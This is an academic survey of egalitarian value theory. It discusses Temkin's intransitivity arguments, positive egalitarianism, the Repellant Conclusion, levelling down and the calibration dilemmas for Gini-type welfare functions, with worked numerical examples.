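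A simple version of the Narrow Person-Affecting View shows how this works. For each outcome, we measure how far each person is below her best level in any available outcome, and add up these losses. A person who doesn't exist in an outcome loses nothing there. We can apply this rule to the variation on Parfit's example in which trade raises the original people to 11, so that A+ is (11, 11, 4, 4).

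| Available outcomes | Loss in A | Loss in A+ | Loss in B | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | – | 4 | A, B |
| A+ and B | – | 8 | 6 | B, A+ |
| A and A+ | 2 | 0 | – | A+, A |
| All three | 2 | 8 | 6 | A, B, A+ |

The first three rows form a cycle, with A better than B, B better than A+, and A+ better than A. The ranking in the last row is transitive. Adding B to the options changes how A+ compares with A, because the two people at 4 could now be at 8. The rule also ranks P, Q and R transitively if all three are available. The three outcomes tie, because in each, one group of ten billion people is 300 units below its best level.

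A drawback of this solution is that A+ is better than A when they are the only options but worse when B is also available. Handfield notes that Temkin's examples make such reversals plausible. Anyone surprised that transitivity fails when the alternatives change should be equally surprised that A+ can change from better than A to worse than A. Handfield concludes that we should avoid mixing judgments that assume different alternatives.

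Temkin's concern about practical reasoning remains, because a person who discards A after comparing it with A+ has lost the option that is best when all three are available. Handfield thinks Temkin exaggerates how much we need to carry conclusions from one set of alternatives to another. He thinks we most need each decision to have at least one option that is not worse than any other, and transitivity within a fixed set guarantees this.

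This is a good answer for someone choosing between options, but it fits less well with telic egalitarianism. A telic egalitarian thinks the inequality in the Divided World is bad even if nobody could ever have reduced it. If its badness depended on which alternatives were available, she would have to know what they were before she could say whether it was bad.

Handfield also argues that if an outcome's own features do not fix how good it is, but "better than" is still transitive, then some pairs of outcomes are probably incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. If we could rank every outcome, we could assign numbers that matched the ranking, and these would act as fixed degrees of goodness. Similarly, "at least two inches taller than" is transitive but doesn't rank people of nearly the same height.

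He thinks incommensurability is easier to accept than a failure of transitivity. Many philosophers already believe in it, and it is easier to defend against "money pumps", in which someone pays for a series of trades and ends up where she started. A person facing two incommensurable options can avoid many of these traps by keeping what she has.

However, it isn't enough to say that A and A+ are incommensurable. If A is better than B and B is better than A+, then by transitivity A is better than A+, so at least one of those two judgments must be rejected. The most likely candidate is the judgment that A is better than B, since A and B contain different numbers of people.

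### Can fixed features produce a cycle?

Persson accepts that equality may be relevant to comparing A+ with B but not to comparing A+ with A. He also argues that transitivity can fail when we consider only outcomes' internal features, which Temkin denies.

Persson's argument starts from the fact that value depends on other properties, as the painfulness of a pinprick depends on the physical stimulation that causes it. Suppose that three stimulations have strengths of 1, 2 and 3 units, and that two of them must differ by at least 2 units to feel different. Then 1 and 2 are equally painful, and so are 2 and 3, but 3 is more painful than 1. Persson argues that the pains from 1 and 2 can't differ slightly without the person noticing, because a pain has no unfelt aspects. "Equally painful" is therefore not transitive, and he concludes that "better than" isn't either.

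In *Reply to Persson*, Temkin (2014) writes that he would welcome this result, since it would give him another argument, but can't make sense of it. If each pain's badness depends only on its own features, the middle pain has a particular degree of badness, which can be the same as the weakest pain's or the strongest pain's, but not both, because those two differ. If we judge that it matches both, we are either making a mistake, as people do with optical illusions, or letting the comparison affect how bad we think it is. Persson denies that numbers can represent value, but Temkin replies that nobody has explained what a view of fixed value without numbers would look like.

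Even if Persson is right about the pains, the example doesn't produce a cycle. "More painful than" remains transitive, because if one stimulation exceeds a second by at least 2 units and the second exceeds a third by at least 2, the first exceeds the third by at least 4. A similar threshold for inequality wouldn't help the argument about mere addition either, because the sums of the gaps in A and A+ are 0 and 24, a difference large enough to matter.

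Muñoz finds Temkin's reply persuasive but thinks fixed features can produce a cycle in another way. An outcome could have several fixed scores instead of one. In Muñoz's example, we have to choose one snack for three people, and the numbers show how good each snack would be for each person.

| Snack | Alan | Betty | Chico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Bananas | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Cherries | 0 | 1 | 2 |

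If we add the numbers, apples score 11, bananas 7 and cherries 3. If we instead call one snack better than another when it is better for most people, apples beat bananas, bananas beat cherries, and cherries beat apples. This is Condorcet's paradox, a problem for majority voting. Muñoz applies it to kinds of value rather than voters, so that one outcome is better than another if it is better in most respects.

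The internal aspects view therefore guarantees transitivity only if we can reduce an outcome's value to a single number or something similar. Temkin had allowed in a footnote that a version of the view without transitivity might be possible, but he did not pursue it.

### Putting the Sequence to a vote

Temkin considers inequality complex because it has several aspects, and these might produce a cycle by majority rule. The table treats his three orderings of the Sequence for ten people as voters. It compares the outcomes with one, five and nine people worse off in pairs and shows which of each pair is better regarding inequality.

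| Comparison | "Better and better" | "Worse, then better" | "Worse and worse" | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or five | Five | One | One | One |
| Five or nine | Nine | Nine | Five | Nine |
| One or nine | Nine | Tie | One | Tie |

The middle outcome comes last, the other two tie, and there is no cycle. This matches the "worse, then better" ordering, because "better and better" and "worse and worse" are exact opposites and cancel out in every comparison.

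A majority vote among the nine complaint measures, with squaring as the extra weight for larger complaints, also produces no cycle. Regarding inequality, the outcome with one person worse off is better than the middle one on seven measures and worse on two. The outcome with nine people worse off is better than the middle one on six measures and worse on three. It is also better than the first outcome on four measures, worse on three and tied on two. So Temkin's conflicting aspects don't automatically make "worse regarding inequality" nontransitive, even under majority voting, which can produce cycles.

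A cycle can occur only if at least one voter ranks the middle outcome best. None of Temkin's three orderings puts it first, but the U-shaped pattern that many people chose in Amiel and Cowell's study does. One score in the next table has this shape. It combines complaints against the best-off person with heavily weighted complaints against all those better off. Higher scores are worse.

| Measure | One worse off | Five worse off | Nine worse off |
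|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints against the best-off person, added | 9 | 45 | 81 |
| Complaints against all those better off, squared and added | 6,561 | 10,125 | 729 |
| U-shaped combination | 90 | 57 | 81 |

The first outcome is better than the middle one on two of the three measures, the middle one is better than the last on two, and the last is better than the first on two. Majority rule among the measures therefore produces a cycle within the ideal of equality, even though the population is fixed and no outcome's score depends on which outcome it is compared with.

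But majority rule is a poor way to combine these measures because it ignores the size of the differences. The fall from 6,561 to 729 counts for no more than the fall from 90 to 81. Muñoz agrees that the rule is implausible for combining values and uses it only to show what is possible. An egalitarian who rescales the measures, gives each a weight and adds them up will get a transitive ranking.

### Thresholds

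Muñoz looks for a more plausible rule that still allows cycles, and uses a relation Handfield invented as a model. One object is "more ertnog" than another if it is at least two inches taller, or if their heights differ by less than two inches and it is heavier. If three objects are 11, 12 and 13 inches tall and weigh 5, 4 and 3 pounds respectively, the first is more ertnog than the second, the second than the third, and the third than the first.

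We can construct a similar rule for equality and welfare. Suppose an outcome is better if its gap is at least 10 units smaller, and if the gaps differ by less than 10, the outcome with more total welfare is better. For two people, consider (10, 10), (14, 8) and (18, 6). Their gaps are 0, 6 and 12, and their totals are 20, 22 and 24. (14, 8) is better than (10, 10), and (18, 6) is better than (14, 8), because in each case the total is higher and the gap is only 6 units larger. But (10, 10) is better than (18, 6), because its gap is 12 units smaller.

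This argument from equality against transitivity needs neither extra people nor shifting scores. It also reflects the reasonable thought that more welfare may justify a little more inequality but does not justify a lot more. Its weakness is the threshold, because under the rule a 6-unit increase in the gap counts for nothing, and so does a further 6-unit increase, yet the two together are decisive.

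The same thought fits a transitive ranking if we give larger gaps extra weight. For example, if we subtract a twentieth of the squared gap from total welfare, (10, 10) scores 20, (14, 8) scores 20.2 and (18, 6) scores 16.8. The first move is then a slight improvement, but the second makes things worse. On this view, the apparent cycle arises because two equal increases in the gap are equally acceptable under the rule, although the second widens a gap that is already large.

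### People who exist in only one outcome

Muñoz also shows how fixed scores can represent person-affecting judgments. We give each outcome a separate score for each person who exists in it and a blank for anyone who doesn't. When we compare two outcomes, we ignore everyone with a blank in either.

| Outcome | First original person | Second original person | First extra person | Second extra person |
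|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| A+ | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If we add up the gains and losses of the people who remain, we get all three of Parfit's judgments. A is better than B by 4 units, because we count only the original people. A+ is exactly as good as A, and B is better than A+ by 4 units. The entries in the table stay the same, but which columns we count depends on which outcomes we compare.

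It is unclear how much this differs from Temkin's view, because we would get the same rankings if we said instead that an outcome's value changes as we delete some of its scores before each comparison. Muñoz allows that the two descriptions may be equivalent but prefers fixed scores. He argues that B is good for the extra people whatever the alternative is, so its value should always include their welfare.

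The premise about mere addition has the same structure. It counts only the gaps between people who exist in both outcomes, so the sum of the gaps for A+ is zero when we compare it with A and 24 when we compare it with B. Whether we describe this as a changing value or as fixed scores used selectively, an egalitarian has to decide whether she accepts counting only those gaps.

There is a strong reason to reject a rule that counts only gaps between people who exist in both outcomes. Compare A+, which is (10, 10, 4, 4), with an outcome in which the original two people are at 10 and two different extra people are also at 10. Only the original two exist in both outcomes, so under this rule we ignore every gap in A+. A+ is then no worse regarding inequality than (10, 10, 10, 10), simply because the people at 4 would not have existed in the more equal outcome. An egalitarian who thinks inequality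 is impersonally bad has no reason to accept this, because the badness of the gap of 6 in A+ is not supposed to depend on whether the people at 4 would have gained from the alternative.

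## Adding people: pairwise measures from 1993 to the present

An egalitarian who thinks that the inequality in A+ is equally bad whatever we compare A+ with must still decide how it compares with the inequality in much larger populations. Because the Sequence has a fixed population, it doesn't help her choose between the sum of the gaps and their average. Comparisons between populations of different sizes can help, but they raise problems for both measures.

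### Do numbers count?

Most economists assume that copying a population leaves its inequality unchanged. Temkin rejects this, although he finds it very plausible and thinks several aspects of inequality support it. He thinks it is worse when more people are unfairly worse off than others, just as more pains are worse than fewer.

Someone could reply that the number of people matters for welfare but not for equality, because these are different kinds of ideal. Temkin answers that we may have to treat them alike to keep our overall judgments consistent. An inconsistency could arise, for example, if we score outcomes by total welfare minus half the average gap over all ordered pairs of people. The average gap in (9, 1) is 4, so that outcome scores 8. The equal outcome (4.5, 4.5) has one unit less welfare but scores 9, so it is better. With ten isolated copies of each pair, the average gap in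 the unequal outcome is still 4, so it scores 98 and the equal one scores 90. The equal outcome is now worse, although each pair is in exactly the same position as before.

The sum of the gaps has the opposite problem. Ten copies of (9, 1) contain 100 gaps of 8, so the sum rises from 8 to 800 while total welfare rises only from 10 to 100. Suppose we subtract a tenth of the sum from total welfare. Then (9, 1) scores 9.2, slightly better than an equal pair with total welfare of 9, but ten copies of (9, 1) score only 20, while ten copies of the equal pair score 90.

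To get the same verdict at every scale, we need a measure that grows in proportion to the population. One such measure is the sum of the gaps divided by the number of people, which is 4 for one pair and 40 for ten copies of that pair. Temkin's appeal to consistency therefore supports the claim that numbers count, but it doesn't support adding every gap at full value.

### The Repellant Conclusion

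Temkin himself found a serious problem with adding up gaps, which he calls the Repellant Conclusion in a passage of his 1993 book that Gustafsson quotes. If we add up complaints against everyone better off, then for any unequal world, however extreme its gaps, some larger world with only tiny gaps has worse inequality. This is so even if everyone in the larger world is better off than everyone in the first.

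For example, let F be (100, 1), and let G contain ten people at 201 and ten at 200. F has a single gap of 99. In G, each of the ten people at 200 is one unit below each of the ten at 201, which makes 100 gaps of 1.

| Measure | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the gaps | 99 | 100 |
| Sum of the gaps, divided by the number of people | 49.5 | 5 |
| Average gap, distinct pairs | 99 | 0.53 |
| Average gap, all ordered pairs | 49.5 | 0.5 |
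| Gini coefficient | 0.49 | 0.0012 |

By the first measure, the inequality in G is slightly worse than the inequality in F. If we change how much each gap counts, G's inequality still becomes worse than F's, but G needs more people. If gaps matter less at high levels, and we measure them between the square roots of the levels, G needs sixteen people at each level. If larger gaps get extra weight, and we square them, it needs a hundred at each level. It also needs a hundred at each level if we divide the sum by the number of people, so the measure that gave consistent rankings in the last example implies the Repellant Conclusion too.

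The Repellant Conclusion is an objection to using the sum to measure how bad inequality is, but not to using it to measure how much inequality there is. *The size of inequality and its badness* distinguishes the amount of inequality from its degree, and this distinction does not imply that a larger amount is worse.

Averages avoid the conclusion because G has so many pairs. But an egalitarian who judges badness by an average has to give up the idea that numbers count. Doubling a population leaves the Gini coefficient and the average over all ordered pairs unchanged, and lowers the average over distinct pairs. Arrhenius traces this fall to the pairs of people at the same level. When (10, 20, 20) doubles, the number of unequal pairs rises from two to eight, but the number of equal pairs rises from one to seven, so equal pairs make up a larger share of the total and lower the average. He thinks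 the verdict is wrong because more people have complaints after the doubling.

Two natural thoughts therefore conflict, because if every further copy of G adds at least some fixed amount of badness, enough copies will be worse than F. We can avoid this conclusion by letting each copy add less and less badness, or by finding something good in G that offsets its many small gaps.

### Counting equal pairs as good

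In 1995 McKerlie suggested counting equality between people as good in itself. Risa Kawchuk made a similar proposal in a thesis the following year. Arrhenius, who credits the thesis as an inspiration, developed the idea in 2013 and called it "positive egalitarianism". On this view, each unequal pair of people makes an outcome worse in terms of what egalitarians should care about, and each equal pair makes it better.

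Temkin and Persson hold the more common view that equality is merely the absence of something bad. Arrhenius and Mosquera, in *Positive Egalitarianism Reconsidered* (2022), call this negative egalitarianism. They compare equality with desert, where it seems good when people get what they deserve as well as bad when they don't. They also take people's favorable attitude toward equality as evidence that it has positive value. This evidence is weak, since people also welcome the mere absence of something bad, as when a medical scan finds no disease.

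Arrhenius relies more on cases. His main one starts with (10, 20) and adds better-off people.

| | (10, 20) | (10, 20, 20) | One person at 10 and 999 at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal pairs | 1 | 2 | 999 |
| Equal pairs | 0 | 1 | 498,501 |
| Sum of the gaps | 10 | 20 | 9,990 |
| Average gap, distinct pairs | 10 | 6.7 | 0.02 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.0005 |

Arrhenius thinks the last outcome is better than the first for an egalitarian, because it is so close to perfect equality. But he thinks the middle one is worse than the first, because one new equal pair doesn't make up for a second gap of 10. The sum supports only the second judgment, and the average and the Gini coefficient support only the first. Positive egalitarianism can support both. If each unit of a gap counts as −1 and each equal pair as some positive number v, any v from just over 0.02 up to 10 supports both judgments.

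The judgment about the last outcome has some independent support. Arrhenius and Mosquera quote a 1986 discussion in which Parfit compares a population split equally between levels 100 and 50 with one that has a small group at 105 and a vast group at 45. The gap is larger in the second population, but Parfit thinks its inequality is no worse overall, because almost everyone in it is equally well off.

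Arrhenius and Mosquera also mention how little the better-off would have to give up to reach equality. The person at 20 in (10, 20) would have to lose 5 units, but each of the 999 only 0.01. Temkin used the same kind of fact to support the opposite conclusion, that the inequality seems more gratuitous. So we can use the size of the necessary sacrifice to judge how near an outcome is to equality, but it doesn't settle how bad the remaining inequality is.

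The Gini coefficient falls as better-off people join (10, 20), even though each adds another gap. Arrhenius and Mosquera conclude that it doesn't fit negative egalitarianism. Strictly speaking, it doesn't fit positive egalitarianism either, because it stays at zero when a perfectly equal population grows, but they count it as a weaker version of that view. However, someone can use the coefficient without thinking that equal pairs are good, because adding pairs with no gap could lower an average even if those pairs had no value.

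### Does positive egalitarianism avoid the Repellant Conclusion?

G has 90 equal pairs, 45 among the people at 201 and 45 among the people at 200, while F has none. If v is 0.5, G scores −100 + 45 = −55 and F scores −99, so G is better.

However, this answer works only while G's population is small. With n people at each of its two levels, G has n(n − 1) equal pairs and n² unequal ones, so there are always fewer equal pairs than unequal ones. With fourteen people at each level and v still at 0.5, there are 182 equal pairs and 196 unequal ones, and G scores −105, which is worse than F. To prevent this, the value of an equal pair, v, has to be greater than the badness of a gap of 1. If v is 2, G scores 80 with ten people at each level, and its score rises as more people are added. But if the gap in G is 3 instead of 1 and v is still 2, G scores −120 with ten people at each level, which is again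 worse than F.

On this simple version, positive egalitarianism blocks the Repellant Conclusion for very small gaps but allows it for modest ones. Arrhenius doesn't commit to fixed values, and other ways of combining the pairs might do better. A defender could also say that the conclusion is less repellent when the gaps in the larger world are big enough to matter.

Arrhenius's suggestion about "rough equality" would make this defense more natural. He proposes that a pair such as (5, 10) might have negative value, (8, 10) no value, (9, 10) some positive value, and (10, 10) the most. On this view, every pair in the original G could be good, since even the unequal ones are nearly equal. The suggestion also helps with Temkin's objection, reported by Arrhenius and Mosquera, that two people almost never have exactly the same welfare, so the value of perfect equality would make little practical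 difference.

Positive egalitarianism has some odd consequences. A perfectly equal population of a thousand is better for equality than a perfectly equal population of ten, and an unequal outcome can be better than an equal one. If v is 2, for example, (10, 10) scores 2, while (10, 10, 10, 9) scores 3, because it has three equal pairs and three gaps of 1.

Arrhenius accepts such results. He says that the larger outcome is better in the respect egalitarians should care about, though not more equal than the smaller one. His defense therefore relies on separating the size of inequality from its value. If v were part of a measure of size, we would have to say that (10, 10, 10, 9) is less unequal than (10, 10), which is plainly false.

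### Segall's objections

The philosopher Shlomi Segall is the main critic of positive egalitarianism. According to Arrhenius and Mosquera, he argued in a 2016 book that adding 998 people at 20 to the population (10, 20) makes inequality worse. His reason was that the person at 10 is then below 999 people instead of one, and that the equality among the others may only emphasize her isolation.

Arrhenius and Mosquera reply that they count all 999 gaps against the larger outcome. They claim only that the equal pairs can outweigh the gaps. Someone who agrees with Segall about this case can choose a lower value for v. Mosquera has also proposed that inequalities are worse when they are concentrated on one person, which resembles Temkin's idea of combining a person's gaps into her complaint. An egalitarian could then value equal pairs and also give weight to isolation, though she would have to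 decide how much.

Segall's other case keeps the population at a thousand. In one outcome, 999 people are at the same level and one person is 49 units below them. In the other, one person is at 1, the next at 2, and so on up to 1,000. Segall thinks the second outcome is better in terms of equality, although nobody in it is equal to anyone else. The reply is convincing here, because the gaps add up to 48,951 in the first outcome and to more than 166 million in the second, so even someone who gives equal pairs no value should prefer the first. Segall's judgment may come from comparing neighbors, who are only one unit apart.

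In *Why We Should be Negative about Positive Egalitarianism* (2019), Segall raises two objections about creating people. The first is that if equal pairs are good, it is in one respect good to create many equally miserable people whose lives are not worth living.

A positive egalitarian could say that equality is good only between people whose lives are worth living, meaning those with welfare above zero. This may look arbitrary, so she might add that inequality also matters only above zero. Segall answers that egalitarians would then have no reason to favour a change from (−10, −2) to (−2, −2), which he finds deeply implausible. His objection applies only if both equality and inequality stop mattering below zero. Someone who denies only that equality is good there can still count the gap of 8 as bad, but she has to explain why inequality matters below zero if equality does not.

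Arrhenius and Mosquera would rather accept the implication. They point out that, according to utilitarians who care only about pleasure and pain, a life of misery with one minute of pleasure is good in one respect, and nobody thinks this refutes utilitarianism. The comparison is imperfect, because the minute of pleasure is good for the person who has it, while it is harder to say who benefits when a miserable person has equally miserable contemporaries. As with levelling down, the reply will satisfy people who already think that something can be good without being good for anyone.

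Segall's second objection is that, if two populations are each perfectly equal, a huge one whose lives are barely worth living would be better for equality than a smaller one whose lives are excellent, because it has more equal pairs. Arrhenius and Mosquera don't find this troubling as a claim about equality alone, but they add that positive egalitarians can avoid it. The total value of equal pairs at low levels of welfare could approach a limit, while the total at high levels grows without one. If the limit were 40 and each equal pair at a high level were worth 1, ten people with excellent lives would form 45 pairs worth 45 units, more than any number of people with poor lives could produce.

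Segall considers both limits and sensitivity to levels, and thinks each is worse than the problem it is meant to solve. One difficulty is that limiting how much equal pairs can offset restores the Repellant Conclusion among badly off people. With twelve people at level 2 and twelve at level 1, there are 144 gaps of 1, and the equal pairs can offset at most 40 of them, so the score is −104 or lower, which is worse than F. A limit on the badness of small gaps would prevent this, but then additional unfair inequalities would eventually stop making the outcome worse.

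A more general worry is that positive egalitarians care about creating people who are equal rather than making people equal. Arrhenius and Mosquera agree that their view ignores whether the same people exist in both outcomes. They suspect that a version without this feature would run into the problems that have defeated person-affecting versions of utilitarianism. Negative egalitarianism also ignores who is in the populations it compares, but it never gives us an egalitarian reason to create anyone, which many egalitarians will count in its favor.

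### Levelling down one person among many

The Repellant Conclusion is about how bad one inequality is compared with another, while Gustafsson's argument is about how much inequality can count against welfare. Gustafsson starts with the simple levelling-down case, where (2, 1) becomes (1, 1), and adds people at the lower level.

Suppose one person in a population of n is at welfare level 2 and everyone else is at 1. If the person at 2 drops to 1, total welfare falls by one unit. That person was one unit above n − 1 others, so the sum of the gaps falls by n − 1. Let w be the amount of welfare that would compensate for one unit of inequality. The change makes the outcome worse overall only if w(n − 1) is less than 1, that is, if w is below 1/(n − 1).

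| Number of people | w must be below |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.1 |
| 1,001 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.000001 |

Since the population can be as large as we like, no weight above zero is low enough for every case. The size of the advantage makes no difference. If one person is at 1.01 and the rest are at 1, levelling down removes only 0.01 units of welfare, but each gap is also only 0.01, so the limit on w is the same.

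A weight this low makes equality almost irrelevant in small populations too. If w is 0.0009, which is low enough for 1,001 people, (100, 1) scores about 100.9 and (50, 50) scores 100. One extra unit of total welfare then outweighs a gap of 99.

In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin considers capping how much an ideal such as equality can count against other ideals. Gustafsson argues that a cap wouldn't help. Suppose that w is 1 and that the badness of inequality can outweigh at most 5 units of welfare. If one person is at 2 and at least five others are at 1, the badness of the inequality reaches the cap and outweighs the one unit of welfare lost by levelling down. To prevent this, the cap would have to be below 1. If the person at the top is at 1.01 instead, the cap would have to be below 0.01, and it would have to approach zero as the gap shrinks.

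Positive egalitarianism makes the problem worse. When the person at 2 drops to 1, n − 1 unequal pairs become equal, so levelling down now both removes bad gaps and adds good equal pairs. Counting rough equality as good doesn't change this, as long as perfect equality is better.

Averages and the Gini coefficient avoid the problem, as Gustafsson notes, because one person's small advantage affects them less as the population grows. We can also avoid it while still letting inequality depend on the number of people. Suppose we divide the sum of the gaps by the number of people, n, and subtract the result from total welfare. Lowering one person by one unit reduces total welfare by one unit, but it reduces the amount subtracted by at most (n − 1)/n, which is less than one. Levelling down is therefore never better overall, however many people there are.

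Adding complaints attracted Temkin because it makes the badness of the whole equal to the total badness of the individual differences. Gustafsson points out that averages and the Gini coefficient lose this simple relation. Dividing the sum by the number of people loses it too, because each gap then counts for less in a larger population. That loss seems acceptable. If we keep the sum as the measure of badness, Gustafsson's argument forces the weight of that badness toward zero, so we should reject that measure if we want inequality to have a substantial weight. The argument doesn't affect the sum as a measure of size, because one person at 2 among many at 1 is part of n − 1 unequal pairs.

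### Calibration dilemmas

Subtracting the sum of the gaps, divided by the number of people, from total welfare has the same effect as weighting people by rank. For (9, 1), the subtraction gives 10 − 4 = 6. Giving the better-off person a weight of 1 and the worse-off person a weight of 3, then dividing by the number of people, also gives (1 × 9 + 3 × 1) / 2 = 6. In larger populations the weights are 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, from best-off to worst-off. This is the standard Gini welfare function. Other functions in the same family use different weights, but a worse-off person never gets less weight than a better-off one.

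In 2023 the philosophers Jacob Nebel and Orri Stefánsson raised a problem for this whole family. They start with a modest preference for equality. Suppose two people next to each other in the ranking could both be at some level w, or one could be at w + 1 and the other at w − 0.9. The choice affects nobody else's level or rank. The unequal option has only 0.1 units more total welfare, so it seems reasonable to prefer the equal one.

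An egalitarian in this family who has that preference must give the better-off person less than 0.9 times the weight of the other. If she has it for every pair of neighbors in the ranking, the weights fall by more than a tenth at each step up, and these reductions multiply. In a population of 100, each person in the better-off half is fifty places above someone in the worse-off half, so the better-off half has less than 0.9⁵⁰ (about half of one percent) of the worse-off half's weight. She must then refuse to let the worse-off fifty lose 2 units each so that the better-off fifty can gain 388 each.

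With 10,000 people, the exponent is 5,000. Nebel and Stefánsson calculate that she must prefer everyone at the same level to an outcome where half the people are 2 units below that level and the other half are 1.23 × 10²²⁹ units above it. This holds even if losing 2 units from an excellent life is trivial.

She could limit the preference to people near the bottom, but this still leads to extreme results in a large population. She could also adopt the standard Gini weights, which fall too slowly to cause such results. But the tenth-best-off person then has a weight of 19 and the eleventh 21, a ratio slightly above 0.9, so the function favors equality in the small case only among the ten best-off people. It is odd for an egalitarian to care most about equality within that group.

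Nebel and Stefánsson show that a different kind of measure can have the same problem. Suppose we judge an outcome by its average welfare minus some multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's levels are spread around the average. Suppose also that two people are at w and two are at w + 100, and that we would refuse to raise one of the lower two by 1 unit if this lowered the other by 0.99. Then we must prefer an outcome where four people are at the same level to one where two of them lose 1 unit and the other two gain a million.

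This second example is less worrying than it looks, because the refusal arises only if we multiply the standard deviation by more than 1.02. Raising half of an equal population increases the average and the standard deviation by the same amount, so with any multiple above 1 the outcome is worse even though nobody loses anything. Anyone who thinks levelling down makes things worse overall should already have rejected a multiple that high.

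Summing the gaps leads to a similar conflict. Suppose that in a population of twenty, two people are at the same level w, with nine people well above them and nine well below. If the two move to w + 1 and w − 0.9, total welfare rises by 0.1. The sum of the gaps rises by 1.9, because the changes in their distances from the other eighteen people cancel out. To prefer that the two stay equal, we need a unit of inequality to count for more than 1/19 of a unit of welfare. To avoid favoring levelling down in Gustafsson's case with twenty people, we need it to count for less than 1/19. No weight meets both requirements, and they are farther apart in larger populations.

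These dilemmas concern the weight given to badness, since everyone can agree that the two middle people are 1.9 units apart and that there is a tenth of a unit more welfare. Nebel and Stefánsson find a similar dilemma for prioritarians, and they take their results as some support for utilitarianism, which gives no extra weight to the worse off. They don't insist on this, and hope someone will find a theory that respects both the small preference and the large one.

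The small preference is easier to doubt. It is natural when we picture two people by themselves, but in a population of 10,000 they are one of almost 50 million pairs. An egalitarian who gives up the preference for this reason has to accept that the same gap matters less because thousands of other people exist. That is compatible with Rabinowicz's claim that the size of a gap doesn't depend on anyone else.
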